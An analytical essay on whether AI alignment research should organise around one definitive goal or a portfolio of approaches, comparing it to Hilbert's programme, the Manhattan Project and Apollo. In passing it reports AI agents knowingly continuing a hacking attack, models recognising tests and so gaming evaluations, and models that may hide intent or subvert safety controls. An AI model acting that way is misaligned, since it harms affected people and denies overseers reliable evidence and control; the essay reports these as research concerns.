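# Should AI alignment research pursue one definitive goal or a portfolio of approaches?

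## What the dispute is about

AI alignment researchers try to make an AI system's aims and behaviour match what its developers, its users or humanity intend. The people who lead and fund this work disagree about how to organise it. Some treat alignment as one problem that researchers must solve before AI transforms the world. Others see many partial lines of work, any of which may fail, so they want to fund them side by side. Governments have faced much the same choice over the atomic bomb, the Moon landing, cancer and fusion power, so there are past cases to learn from.

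The worry behind alignment research goes back at least to 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who put a purpose into a machine had better be sure it is the one they want. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites Wiener and a 2026 case in which AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) took part in a hacking attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents' output showed that they had identified the attack as unintended but continued anyway. One agent's stated reasoning included the words "task impossible, peers doing it". The evaluation group METR classed the episode as a misalignment incident.

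The field's main concern, though, is systems that do not exist yet. These include transformative AI, which would change society on the scale of the industrial revolution, and superintelligence, which would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Hubinger (2025), who leads a team at the AI company Anthropic that stress-tests alignment methods, judged most current large language models (the systems behind chatbots) to be "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, but remained very worried about their successors. One general reason for such worry, given by Britain's AI Security Institute in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* (2026), is that methods that work on today's models may stop working as systems become more capable and autonomous. So a researcher can succeed with every model now on sale and still not know whether the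 field is any closer to aligning future ones.

### What alignment researchers do

More people work on training from feedback than on any other approach. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the kind they preferred. In a variant called Constitutional AI, the feedback is based on a written list of principles. In its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), Arb Research estimated the staff who adjust models in this general way at more than 500 full-time equivalents "in some sense". It estimated 10 to 50 for unlearning, the attempt to delete dangerous knowledge or habits from a model. The figures are rough because the reviewers spent about two hours on each entry.

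Feedback becomes less reliable when people can no longer tell a good answer from a bad one. *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs* (2025) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising AI whose outputs exceed what humans can evaluate. A common proposal is to have one AI system criticise another's work, so that a person only has to judge the criticism.

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network, while other researchers judge it by its outputs. *Interpretability as Alignment* (2025) argues for interpretability on the grounds that training on human preferences shapes a model's outputs but yields little evidence that an outside auditor could verify.

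Evaluation means testing models for dangerous abilities and bad tendencies. The methods are still new, and models have begun to recognise when they are being tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, saw this so often in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its own tests could not give reliable evidence of alignment.

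Theorists look for principles that might hold for AI systems that nobody has built yet. The AI Security Institute is funding the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris to apply the economics of incentives and information to the control of AI. It is also funding Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford to test a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make the outcome easier to predict.

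### Who sets the direction

Nobody directs alignment research as a whole. AI companies decide what their own safety teams work on, and Arb Research estimated that these teams made up less than 5 percent of staff at each of five large companies. Google DeepMind had published a research agenda for alignment, and Anthropic had published several documents that amount to one. OpenAI had not published an agenda or named a successor to Superalignment, an earlier team that had a goal with a deadline. Even within a company, leaders may have limited control over what researchers work on. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of researchers, "they're going to work on what they're going to work on".

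Commercial value also affects what companies pursue. Anthropic explained in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it keeps safety and interpretability research in-house because the work has for-profit value as well as public benefit. This leaves open who pays for alignment work that has no for-profit value.

Philanthropic funders pay for some alignment research. According to figures gathered by the funding platform Manifund, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and the training and recruitment of researchers. It is allocating $1 billion to catastrophic risks of all kinds in 2026. It also paid for Arb Research's review. Many organisations have several funders at once. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research non-profit FAR.AI named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences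 and a fund backed by an AI industry body among its principal supporters.

Government institutes have less money, but they can attract people from outside the field. The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and its first round supported 60 projects. In February 2026 the fund held £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and the institute planned a second round for the summer. But the institute says on its page for *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. A programme that funds many approaches depends on its sponsor's plans as much as any other programme does.

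The Singapore document is the closest thing to a common plan. In it, more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities in 13 countries set out research priorities. Casper and colleagues call it a scientific consensus, not a policy document. Funders can use it as a guide, but it cannot require anyone to work on a particular priority.

### Missions and portfolios

A definitive goal is a single end state that a field organizes its work around, with a test that shows when someone has reached it. A mission is a funded programme with a definitive goal, usually a deadline, and someone with authority to direct the work. Apollo is the familiar example. NASA directed the work, and the goal was to land a man on the Moon and bring him back safely before the end of the 1960s. A milestone is an intermediate result, often with a date, that people use to judge whether a programme is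 on course. The first docking of two spacecraft in orbit, in 1966, was a milestone for NASA because its chosen route to the Moon required docking.

A portfolio is a set of research approaches that funders support together so that success does not depend on any one of them. For example, the UK government's call for applications, *The Alignment Project*, asks for greater "diversity of ideas and approaches".

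A mission can use parallel methods, meaning that it pursues several routes to one goal at once until one of them works. The builders of the atomic bomb developed several ways of producing its explosive material at the same time because they did not know which would work. A portfolio can be looser, since its projects may have different criteria for success. But even 60 grants do not make a portfolio if every project rests on the same assumption, because they would all fail if that assumption were false.

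### Three meanings of "one goal"

People who say that alignment should have one goal may mean a shared purpose, a shared test of success or a shared method. With a shared purpose, researchers agree on what the work is for. With a shared test, they also agree on what observation would show that the work is done. With a shared method, they all follow the same technical route.

People can agree on purpose without agreeing on the other two, and alignment is a good example. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) describes the effort as steering advanced AI to act reliably as we intend. The glossary by Casper and colleagues gives a similar description, referring to intended "behaviour, goals, and values", and adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Few people in the field would dispute either wording.

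Researchers disagree about how to tell whether an AI system is aligned. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) distinguishes three standards that researchers use. Under Task Reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what we want, which in practice means what its developers want. Under Social Judiciousness, an AI is misaligned if its use creates or worsens undesirable trends in society. A recommender system that wins clicks as its designers intended but polarizes its audience meets the first standard and fails the second. Under Takeover Avoidance, an AI is misaligned if it optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world. The main fear is a system that hides its objective until humans can no longer interfere. The phrase "AI alignment" came out of research on takeover around 2016, and other researchers later adopted it for their own concerns.

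People with different concerns can judge the same result in opposite ways. Suppose a company gets its model to invent facts less often. That is progress in Task Reliability, and probably in Social Judiciousness too, since the model will spread fewer falsehoods. Jha and colleagues point out that someone worried about takeover may object to the change because it makes the model more competent without adding a safeguard against misdirected competence.

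The dispute may partly reflect these researchers' three different purposes, and Jha and colleagues think the common name hides disagreements about values. But even people with similar fears can share a purpose without having a settled test for whether it has been achieved. Hubinger can consistently call present models well aligned and the problem unsolved, because good behaviour now is not Hubinger's test for solving it. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, counts improving "our understanding of what we're aiming for", and of how to measure it, as a kind of alignment research. Apollo's engineers also had a great deal to find out, but they already knew what would count as standing on the Moon.

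Methods differ at least as much. According to Arb Research, the case for refining models through feedback depends on many assumptions, including that a model will find it hard to deceive people on its first attempt. Researchers who work on "control" instead assume that early transformative AIs are misaligned and actively trying to subvert safety measures, and they design procedures for getting useful work out of them anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have people in both camps.

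People can also set a test of success well before they choose a method. President Kennedy set Apollo's goal in May 1961, and NASA took more than a year to decide how its crews would land on the Moon.

### Where the two sides disagree

Much of the dispute comes from confusing purpose, test and method. A current statement from one side is the first aim in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026): "The technical problems of AI safety are solved." Anthropic explains this as powerful AI that people can develop and deploy "without severe, irreversible harms". This aim states a purpose but has no date, and it is hard to see what observation would show that it had been met, since years without a catastrophe would show only that none had happened so far. It also doesn't commit Anthropic to a method. Arb Research counted 13 safety teams at the company, working on everything from interpretability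 to the character of its models.

On the other side, Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said in the UK government announcement that "we need independent teams testing different assumptions and approaches". Krakovna (2017) made the same argument in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, when the field was far smaller. Glaese was speaking as a contributor to a fund that supports outside teams, so the statement fits the occasion. Taken literally, it is compatible with Anthropic's statement, because it is about methods, and Glaese also spoke of the hardest problems and who could solve them in nearly the same words Anthropic uses for its purpose.

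Real disagreement begins when a decision depends on the test for whether alignment has been solved. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers human extinction from AI a real possibility, wants all AI development to stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Großmann quotes this demand and rejects the idea behind it, arguing that safety work must continue whatever properties of a model have been verified. The institute's policy would require a shared test for when to lift the ban, but not a shared method for solving alignment.

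The two sides have to settle whether alignment should become a mission, with a test, perhaps a date, and somebody who has the power to move people and money towards it. A person who fully accepts the shared purpose can answer either way.

The history of missions bears on the answer. It matters what they sped up and whether the same results would have come at about the same time without them, and it matters equally what other research they held back. Economists call it crowding out when a programme takes money, people or prestige from other research. Alignment occupies under 5 percent of the staff at the leading companies, so it has few people to spare for whatever a mission leaves aside. Milestones can also be gamed, which means meeting their letter without making the progress they were supposed to show. Managers and contractors have always been able to do this, and in alignment the system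 under test may do it too, as Apollo Research's trouble with Claude 4.6 suggests.

The hardest question is whether alignment resembles the cases in which missions worked. NASA had a fixed target while it improved its rockets, whereas alignment researchers work on systems that their own employers keep making more capable, on a timetable the researchers do not set. Leaders at three of the companies in Arb Research's comparison had given dates for the full automation of AI research, the earliest of them mid-2027. These dates seem to be a reason for urgency, and so for a mission, but a mission also needs an end state that people can recognise, which a deadline does not supply.

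## Can "alignment is solved" be a definite goal?

A field can organise itself around a goal only if the goal meets four conditions. People need to agree on a test for success, or they will disagree about whether to stop. The goal has to stay achieved, or the work becomes a permanent duty. It should be a single problem, so that one group's progress isn't another's setback. And it has to be achievable. The Moon landing met all four conditions. Everyone agreed on what a landing was, and no later event could undo it. In 1961 nobody had shown that the goal was achievable, but nothing in physics ruled it out.

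Friederich and Dung (2026), in *Against the Manhattan project framing of AI alignment*, doubt that alignment is a goal of this kind. The name refers to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. People who use the framing treat alignment as binary, as a natural kind, as mainly a technical and scientific problem, as realistically achievable, or as clearly operationalizable, meaning that researchers can turn it into something they can measure. Friederich and Dung conclude that each of these assumptions may be false. Some could be false while others are true, and other writers have made much of the argument for and against them.

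### The five assumptions

In practice, AI companies treat alignment as a matter of degree, not as something a system either has or lacks. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, describes steady improvement in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). To measure alignment, Anthropic has one AI agent try to get a model to misbehave, for instance by threatening it with shutdown, and another model judge the result. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better than Anthropic's May models, and Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also reports that models have become more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

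Still, something that comes in degrees can have a threshold. Some aircraft are safer than others, but regulators decide which ones may fly. For AI, the threshold depends on how much people use it. Großmann points out that even a very small failure rate produces many failures at scale. Suppose a system has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each use, independent of other uses. The chance of at least one failure in a million uses is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63 percent, and a billion uses would produce about a thousand failures. A failure rate that is acceptable in a small trial may be unacceptable once a company releases the model to everyone. So people can make alignment binary by choosing a threshold, but they will have to choose again as AI becomes more powerful and more widely used.

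A natural kind is a category that exists whether or not anyone finds it useful, as gold does. If alignment were one, researchers could study it in a chatbot and expect to learn about alignment in general. Jha and colleagues give good reasons to doubt this. Their three standards make different demands and apply to different things. Task Reliability is about behaviour that developers can measure locally, while Social Judiciousness is about AI systems in the settings where people use them. Takeover Avoidance concerns what a far more powerful future system would be optimizing for. The standards can also conflict. For example, a developer might train a model so that its written reasoning never looks objectionable. That may please users, but it can also teach the model to hide its intent, which could raise the risk of takeover.

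Jha and colleagues conclude from conflicts like this that no single ideal could unify the three standards. They compare the standards to "red all over" and "green all over", which nothing can be at the same time. This conclusion seems hasty. A drug may lower a patient's blood pressure and harm the kidneys, but doctors can still have the single goal of keeping the patient healthy. The examples show that some interventions help by one standard and hurt by another, which doesn't rule out a system that meets all three.

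Jha and colleagues respond more convincingly to a milder objection, that the standards rarely conflict in practice. They agree that some work, such as filtering training data, may help with both Social Judiciousness and Takeover Avoidance while barely reducing Task Reliability. But they note that an auditor who doesn't distinguish the standards may test a model for demographic bias when the real worry is that it could copy itself.

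A definitive goal doesn't have to be a natural kind; "landing on the Moon" isn't one. A funder could choose Takeover Avoidance and build a mission around it, but if the mission succeeded, announcing that "alignment" was solved would mislead people who use the word for something else. Some of the disagreement about this choice is factual. As Jha and colleagues observe, almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give it low priority must find it implausible, and evidence could change their minds.

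Treating alignment as mainly technical leaves open whose intentions count. Nate Sharpe argues in *Why “Solving Alignment” Is Likely a Category Mistake* that each candidate has a problem. Individual users may want harmful things, shareholders want profit, a majority may oppress a minority, and developers are a small and unrepresentative group. An objective morality would settle the question if anyone could find it, but people who relied on an AI to find it would first have to know that the AI was aligned. Machine-learning experiments can't determine whose intentions should count. Dung argues in *Values in science and AI alignment research* that values strongly influence even experimental alignment research, and that the field handles this influence badly.

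Großmann adds that aligning each system would not be enough, because alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems may not be aligned as a group. In one study Großmann describes, Shen and colleagues built teams of agents from models trained to follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written principles. The teams met business goals better than single agents did but scored worse on ethical criteria. Großmann concedes that no study of this kind established that its individual agents were perfectly aligned to start with.

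Defenders can answer these objections by separating the technical problem from the rest and leaving the rest to others. In *Jan Leike on OpenAI’s massive push to make superintelligence safe* (2023), an interview from Leike's time at OpenAI, Leike listed several problems that a technical solution would leave open, including misuse and companies that align AI to shareholder returns at everyone else's expense. Leike still thought the technical part critically important. Gabriel and Keeling, whom Großmann cites, try to make the choice of values more tractable by aligning AI with principles that come out of a fair process, so that nobody has to find the one correct set of values. Großmann thinks this is more plausible but says that it moves the difficulty to defining a fair process. That seems right, so a mission could take on the technical part only if somebody else took on the rest.

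Großmann's most direct argument is against the assumption that alignment is achievable. One way to show that a system is aligned would be to verify it, as computer scientists verify that a program meets its specification. But checking even simple properties of a common type of neural network is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Großmann also cites a stronger result by Agarwal for systems that can carry out any computation. Whether such a system has a given alignment property on every input is undecidable, which means that no procedure can answer the question correctly for all such systems. Testing doesn't solve the problem, because a finite number of tests can't cover an unlimited range of inputs.

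These theorems rule out less than Großmann's title suggests, because they concern a general procedure that would work for every system. Nobody can write a program that determines, for every program, whether it will ever stop, yet programmers often prove that a particular program stops. AI developers could likewise restrict themselves to systems that they can verify. Großmann accepts that narrow alignment problems may be solvable and discusses a proposal called Guaranteed Safe AI, which combines a model of the world, a specification of safe behaviour and a verifier. The guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification. That is a serious limitation for an AI system operating in society, but it does not prove that alignment is impossible.

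Other researchers think alignment is achievable because they can keep trying. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit an AI safety job believing that current strategies will be enough: "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". The article also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, had lowered his estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even with no further progress on alignment. Leike, who is also optimistic, warns that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what today's models produce. Trial and error could be harder with models whose output they can't understand, because they might not notice the errors.

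The main difficulty in measuring alignment is telling apart a system that truly wants to help and one that pretends to whenever people are looking, which is how Leike described the job in a 2023 interview published by 80,000 Hours. Großmann argues that harmful results can't serve as the test, because an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. People need to fix the target beforehand, because if they decide what they intended only after the event, they can call almost any bad outcome misalignment.

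Leike proposed using one set of methods to train a system and a separate set, never used in training, to check whether the training worked. Researchers can also look inside the model, erase its memory and see whether its answers stay consistent. Leike calls automated audits the best measure available, "albeit very imperfect". But much of this evidence depends on people being able to understand the model's output, so alignment is partly measurable today, and hardest to measure in the systems that worry people most.

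### Does the framing favour faster development?

Friederich and Dung also argue that the framing may bias public debate and decisions towards developing and deploying AI faster than is responsible. If alignment is treated as a technical problem that can be finished, a company can keep building while its specialists work on it, and has little reason to wait once they announce success. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats a harsher charge from Gebru and Torres that the technical focus, together with talk of a threat to human survival, helps developers evade accountability. Leike's 2023 interview is partly open to these criticisms. He said that a halt would need the agreement of rival companies, new start-ups and chip makers, and he wanted to solve alignment even if nobody got extra time.

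But people can use the same framing to argue for the opposite policy. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's demand to stop AI development until alignment is solved makes sense only if alignment can be solved. The framing doesn't settle whether developers must show that the problem is solved before they continue or critics must show that it isn't before anyone has to stop. If the framing has favoured speed in practice, the reason may be that companies have more money and influence than the people who want a halt. Showing that the framing itself makes a difference would require evidence of how it has affected decisions.

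Großmann has a different worry, which applies to both camps. People who wait for a solution that may never come could put off measures that society already needs. For example, AI makes it easy to submit more applications and legal filings than institutions can handle, and work on aligning a single model won't prepare them for that.

### What would count as solving it

In the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to define success in terms of two goals, safety and benefits. Safety means avoiding a "loss of control", in which AI systems seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, until they dominate the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. Benefits means having access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do. But people who pursue the benefits may lose control. Carlsmith distinguishes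 four outcomes.

| Outcome | Do humans lose control? | Do they build superintelligent agents? | Can they safely use the agents' main abilities? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed | Yes | Usually | No |
| Avoided | No | No | There are none to use |
| Handled | No | Yes | No, or only for limited tasks |
| Solved | No | Yes | Yes |

Carlsmith wants to keep all the alternatives to failure open, including giving up some of the benefits for safety. The essays focus on solving the problem because he thinks people may well build superintelligent agents soon, even if it would have been better not to.

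This definition requires less than the word "solve" suggests. Developers would not have to know how to make still more powerful systems safe, or how to keep up with reckless competitors. The AI would not have to share human values completely. Carlsmith doesn't even require that the world stay safe for the next few decades, so a company could count as having solved the problem even if another company's rogue AI was already loose. He sets the bar here because people would then have safe, superintelligent help with whatever remained. He thinks the field has tried too hard to "solve the whole future" in advance.

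Carlsmith avoids much of Großmann's criticism by asking for less. Großmann's theorems count against general guarantees, which Carlsmith doesn't ask for. Disagreement about values also matters less, since in the typical case nearly everyone would recognise a loss of control as a disaster. But the result may not last, and success would be harder to recognise than failure. People would probably know if they had lost control, but they would have no equally obvious sign that a superintelligence was safe to use, because a dangerous one might behave well until it was strong enough to stop pretending.

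Leike's target is narrower still. In 2023 he said that nobody knew how to align superintelligence and that perhaps nobody alive could work it out, but that researchers only had to align the next generation of systems, "GPT-N+1". The plan, for which OpenAI gave its team four years, resembles a proof by induction. Humans first align a system that is about as good at alignment research as the best human researchers. If those humans could have worked out how to align the following generation, the system can too. Each newly aligned generation then aligns its successor, until the process reaches superintelligence.

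Like a proof by induction, the plan fails if any step fails. If there were ten steps, each with an independent 95 percent chance of success, the plan would succeed only about 60 percent of the time. For this reason Leike wanted researchers to be confident at every step before they relied on the new system. Mistakes might also carry over from one step to the next. A commenter on Leike's 2026 essay pointed out that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas closely related models may all make the same ones. Leike admits that Anthropic made little progress in 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear measure of success and include automated alignment research. He hopes to address this by starting with the parts of the research that can be measured and by having models replicate their most interesting findings many times.

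The main advantage of the narrower target is that alignment researchers can check the first step, because they can read the AI researcher's work and know the subject. Leike still held to this plan in 2026, when Claude was writing almost all of the research code. But there will always be another generation of models. Researchers, or the AI systems that take over from them, have to align each one, which makes the work look more like maintenance than like a problem with a solution.

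Sharpe thinks this is what alignment has always been. On this view, talking about solving alignment is a category mistake, like talking about solving a marriage or international relations, which people have to maintain as the parties change. AI may even change the values it is meant to match. Großmann suggests, for instance, that people who deal with AI agents every day may gradually become more willing to let AI act on its own, and would then judge its behaviour by different values.

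A commenter on Sharpe's essay replied that an automated system that was good at managing, maintaining and negotiating such relations would be the solution. This is a good reply, because a field can aim at a definite result even when the thing its researchers care about needs constant adjustment. The thermostat, for example, was a definite invention, even though the temperature of a room is never fixed for ever.

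The owner of a thermostat can check it against a thermometer, but nobody has an independent instrument for checking whether an AI is managing human affairs for humans' benefit. The commenter also expected that such a system would have to "win" against other systems, including humans, and acknowledged that many people think nobody should aim for that. Carlsmith has a related concern that trying to make the world permanently safe from loss of control seems like an attempt to control the future too much.

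### Hilbert's problems and Hilbert's programme

None of these proposals removes the possibility that the goal is unreachable. Mathematicians once organised their work around a goal, set by David Hilbert, that turned out to be unreachable. Hilbert had earlier given them something more like a portfolio. On 8 August 1900, he presented ten unsolved problems in Paris from a list of 23, according to the mathematics-history site MacTutor. Nobody funded the list as a portfolio, but the problems came from many parts of mathematics, and a failure on one did little harm to work on the others. Hilbert observed in *Mathematical Problems* (1900) that each age has its own problems, which the next age either solves or "casts aside as profitless".

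In the 1920s Hilbert pursued a single goal. Mathematicians had found contradictions in set theory, and he wanted to show that classical mathematics was free of them. Mathematicians would first write out all of classical mathematics as a formal system, with explicit axioms and rules of proof. They would then prove that the system could never produce a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, using only "finitary" reasoning (elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program*, Hilbert proposed the programme in this form in 1921, and logicians including Paul Bernays, Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann made significant progress on it during the decade.

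This goal was better defined than any version of alignment. Success would be a proof that other mathematicians could check and that would hold permanently. The only unknown was whether such a proof existed.

In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that it almost certainly did not. He assigned numbers to formulas and proofs, which turned statements about what a formal system S can prove into statements of arithmetic. One such statement, usually written Con(S), expresses that S is consistent. Gödel showed that if S is consistent, has axioms that a mechanical procedure can list, and contains enough arithmetic, then S cannot prove Con(S). On the usual view, finitary reasoning is only a small part of what a system for classical mathematics can prove, so it can't prove that system's consistency either.

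Even then, logicians disagreed about what was left of the programme. According to *In the Shadow of Incompleteness*, von Neumann and Herbrand thought that Gödel had undermined it, while Gödel and Bernays thought that proof theory, the mathematical study of proofs that Hilbert had started, could still develop. Gerhard Gentzen did develop it in the 1930s, creating the two main kinds of formal system that proof theorists use today. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces connections from one of them to computer science. Gentzen also proved that arithmetic is consistent, using a principle that went beyond Hilbert's finitary methods. Later logicians replaced the original goal with more modest ones, asking which parts of mathematics they could justify from which assumptions.

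Zach (2006) also credits this line of work with the answer to the decision problem, which asks for a mechanical procedure to determine whether any given formula of logic is valid. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that no such procedure exists. To do so, they had to define "mechanical procedure" precisely, which helped found computability theory. The proofs Großmann cites that alignment is undecidable use concepts that came out of Hilbert's failed programme.

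So a goal can organize good research even if nobody can reach it. It helped that Hilbert's goal was precise enough to refute. Zach notes that Gödel found his theorems while trying to prove the consistency of analysis, which means he was working towards the goal. "Alignment is solved" is too vague to refute, but "a procedure that can certify any AI system" is precise enough that theorems rule it out, and those theorems give researchers a reason to look for restricted systems that they can verify. A field whose goal may be impossible should therefore state it as exactly as it can and encourage some of its members to try to prove it impossible.

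Hilbert's case is encouraging partly because so little depended on his success. Mathematicians kept proving theorems without a consistency proof, and nobody was in danger. If a company built a superintelligence expecting its researchers to learn soon how to align it, the same kind of failure would put people in danger, however much the researchers learned from it. Alignment researchers also can't count on someone proving in time that their goal is impossible, as Gödel did with Hilbert's, because most of their evidence comes from experiments, and a run of failed experiments doesn't prove that the next one will fail.

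## What single missions accelerated, and under what conditions

Hilbert's programme had a precise goal that nobody could reach. The Manhattan Project and Apollo also had precise goals, but they met them within a decade, which is why supporters of missions often cite them. The US Army took charge of the atomic bomb project in 1942 and had working bombs in 1945. NASA received its order in 1961 to land on the Moon and did so in 1969. The two programmes chose their methods in very different ways, but neither succeeded by committing to one method at the start.

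### The atomic bomb

In an atomic bomb, neutrons split atoms, which release more neutrons, which split more atoms. In 1942 physicists knew of two materials that could sustain this chain reaction, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is hard to separate from the rest because the atoms differ only slightly in mass. Scientists had discovered plutonium only in 1941, and making it in quantity would take nuclear reactors, which did not yet exist.

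By 1941, scientists had identified seven methods of separating uranium (Lenfle, 2011, *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*). In May 1942, the committee in charge of the research compared three of them, electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge, along with the plutonium route. According to the Department of Energy's project history (2010), the committee could not tell which was ahead, so on 23 May it recommended pursuing all four as fast as possible. James Conant, one of the project's scientific leaders, had warned that anyone who dropped a method at this stage might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously".

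General Leslie Groves took command of the Manhattan Project in September 1942. In October he asked the scientists in Chicago how accurately they could estimate the amount of fissile material a bomb would need. He expected an answer like 25 or 50 percent, but they told him they were probably right to within a factor of ten. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anything between ten and a thousand guests.

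He responded by spending money to save time. On 12 November the project's leaders cancelled the centrifuge because vibration kept breaking parts of the trial model. They moved the other three routes to full-scale plants without building pilot plants first. On 1 December Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start on the plutonium works. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction the next day.

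Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists the cost of each part of the project through the end of 1945, for a total of $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time. But the Department of Energy puts spending by the end of the war at about $2.2 billion.

| Part of the project | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion plant | $512 million | 27% |
| Electromagnetic plant | $478 million | 25% |
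| Thermal diffusion plant | $16 million | 1% |
| Plutonium works at Hanford | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs | $74 million | 4% |
| Everything else | $420 million | 22% |

More than half of the money went to three methods of doing the same job. Most of the project's expense came from building factories before anyone knew which of them would work.

By the spring of 1944 it looked as if none of the Manhattan Project's routes to a bomb would work. The magnets in the electromagnetic plant had short-circuited, and its first four units did not run together until April, four months late. The gaseous diffusion plant still had no usable barrier. For plutonium, Los Alamos had planned to use a gun design, which fires one piece of material into another to make a mass large enough to explode. In April the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor,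 and the atoms split spontaneously at five times the rate of those in an earlier sample from a particle accelerator. The reactor had turned some of the plutonium into a heavier form, whose stray neutrons would set off the reaction before the two pieces met. On 17 July 1944 the project's leaders stopped work on the plutonium gun. The gun design still suited uranium, but they had almost no enriched uranium, and they had no working design for the plutonium they would soon receive.

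They solved this problem by adding a fourth method of enrichment and using the methods in sequence. The physicist Philip Abelson had been working on the fourth method, thermal diffusion, for the Navy, but the project's leaders had considered it too slow. Groves had not kept up with the work because President Roosevelt wanted the Navy kept out of the bomb project. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested using Abelson's method to enrich uranium slightly before the other plants took over. Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a plant with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's. By the spring of 1945, uranium was going through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then the electromagnetic plant, so methods that had been rivals were now stages of one process.

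For plutonium, Oppenheimer turned to implosion, in which explosives squeeze a core evenly from all sides. A small group had been working on it as a backup. Within two weeks he had reorganised the whole laboratory around it. In a letter to Groves on 18 July, he proposed winding down the gun work so that the laboratory could restart it at any point in the next month and lose no more than a month. On 16 July 1945 the project tested an implosion bomb in New Mexico, and it exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. The United States dropped the uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima without testing it first, and an implosion bomb destroyed much of Nagasaki three days later.

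Lenfle argues that the Manhattan Project's leaders saved it by moving people between methods, combining methods and adding one that they had rejected. Earlier writers had treated parallel methods as a race in which the manager waits to see which is winning. Two conditions made the leaders' changes possible. Each enrichment plant took in uranium and put out slightly richer uranium, so engineers could chain the plants together without redesigning everything. Groves and Oppenheimer could also see the whole project and had the power to rearrange it, which Lenfle considers indispensable. Nobody is in that position when grants come from separate funders. However, Lenfle studied only one project, a famous success, so the study doesn't show how often such projects succeed.

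The Manhattan Project almost certainly got the bomb sooner. Lenfle thinks that with less urgency the leaders would have done more basic research first and the bomb would have taken years longer. Whether it arrived soon enough depends on the purpose. In a comment on *Manhattan project for aligned AI* (van Merwijk, 2022), one reader calls the project a failure because Germany surrendered before the bomb was ready, and many of the scientists had joined to beat Germany. Van Merwijk replied that the better test was whether the project got the bomb before an Axis power did. Running several methods at once did not keep the project from dropping the best one. The same reader points out that the centrifuge, the only method the leaders cancelled, is now the preferred way to enrich uranium and might have produced a bomb in 1944 if somebody had thought of a later improvement.

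### Apollo

Anyone with a television could check whether NASA had met Apollo's deadline. NASA's *60 years ago* describes three ways of landing on the Moon that the agency considered. Direct ascent meant landing a complete return rocket on the Moon, which required a launcher called Nova with nearly twice the thrust of the Saturn V that NASA eventually used. Earth orbit rendezvous also meant landing a large craft, but NASA would launch it in pieces and join them near Earth. In lunar orbit rendezvous, the main ship circled the Moon while two astronauts went down in a small lander and came back up to meet it. This saved a great deal of weight, but nobody could rescue the crew if the meeting failed.

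NASA's *Enchanted Rendezvous*, a history of the decision, shows how close the agency came to choosing the wrong method. Early in 1961 a committee under George Low concluded that developing more than one method would cost too much, and it recommended direct ascent. Low had asked a single member to look into lunar orbit rendezvous, and later said he had been mistaken to rely on that person's opinion. A second committee met in June. A senior official, Abe Silverstein, told its members to forget about any kind of rendezvous. They considered several kinds anyway, but lunar orbit rendezvous came a distant third, and none of the six people who voted put it first. John Houbolt, an engineer who had been promoting the idea for months, bypassed his superiors and wrote to NASA's associate administrator, Robert Seamans, in May and again in November. Seamans ordered a new comparison, and on 11 July 1962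 NASA announced that it would use lunar orbit rendezvous.

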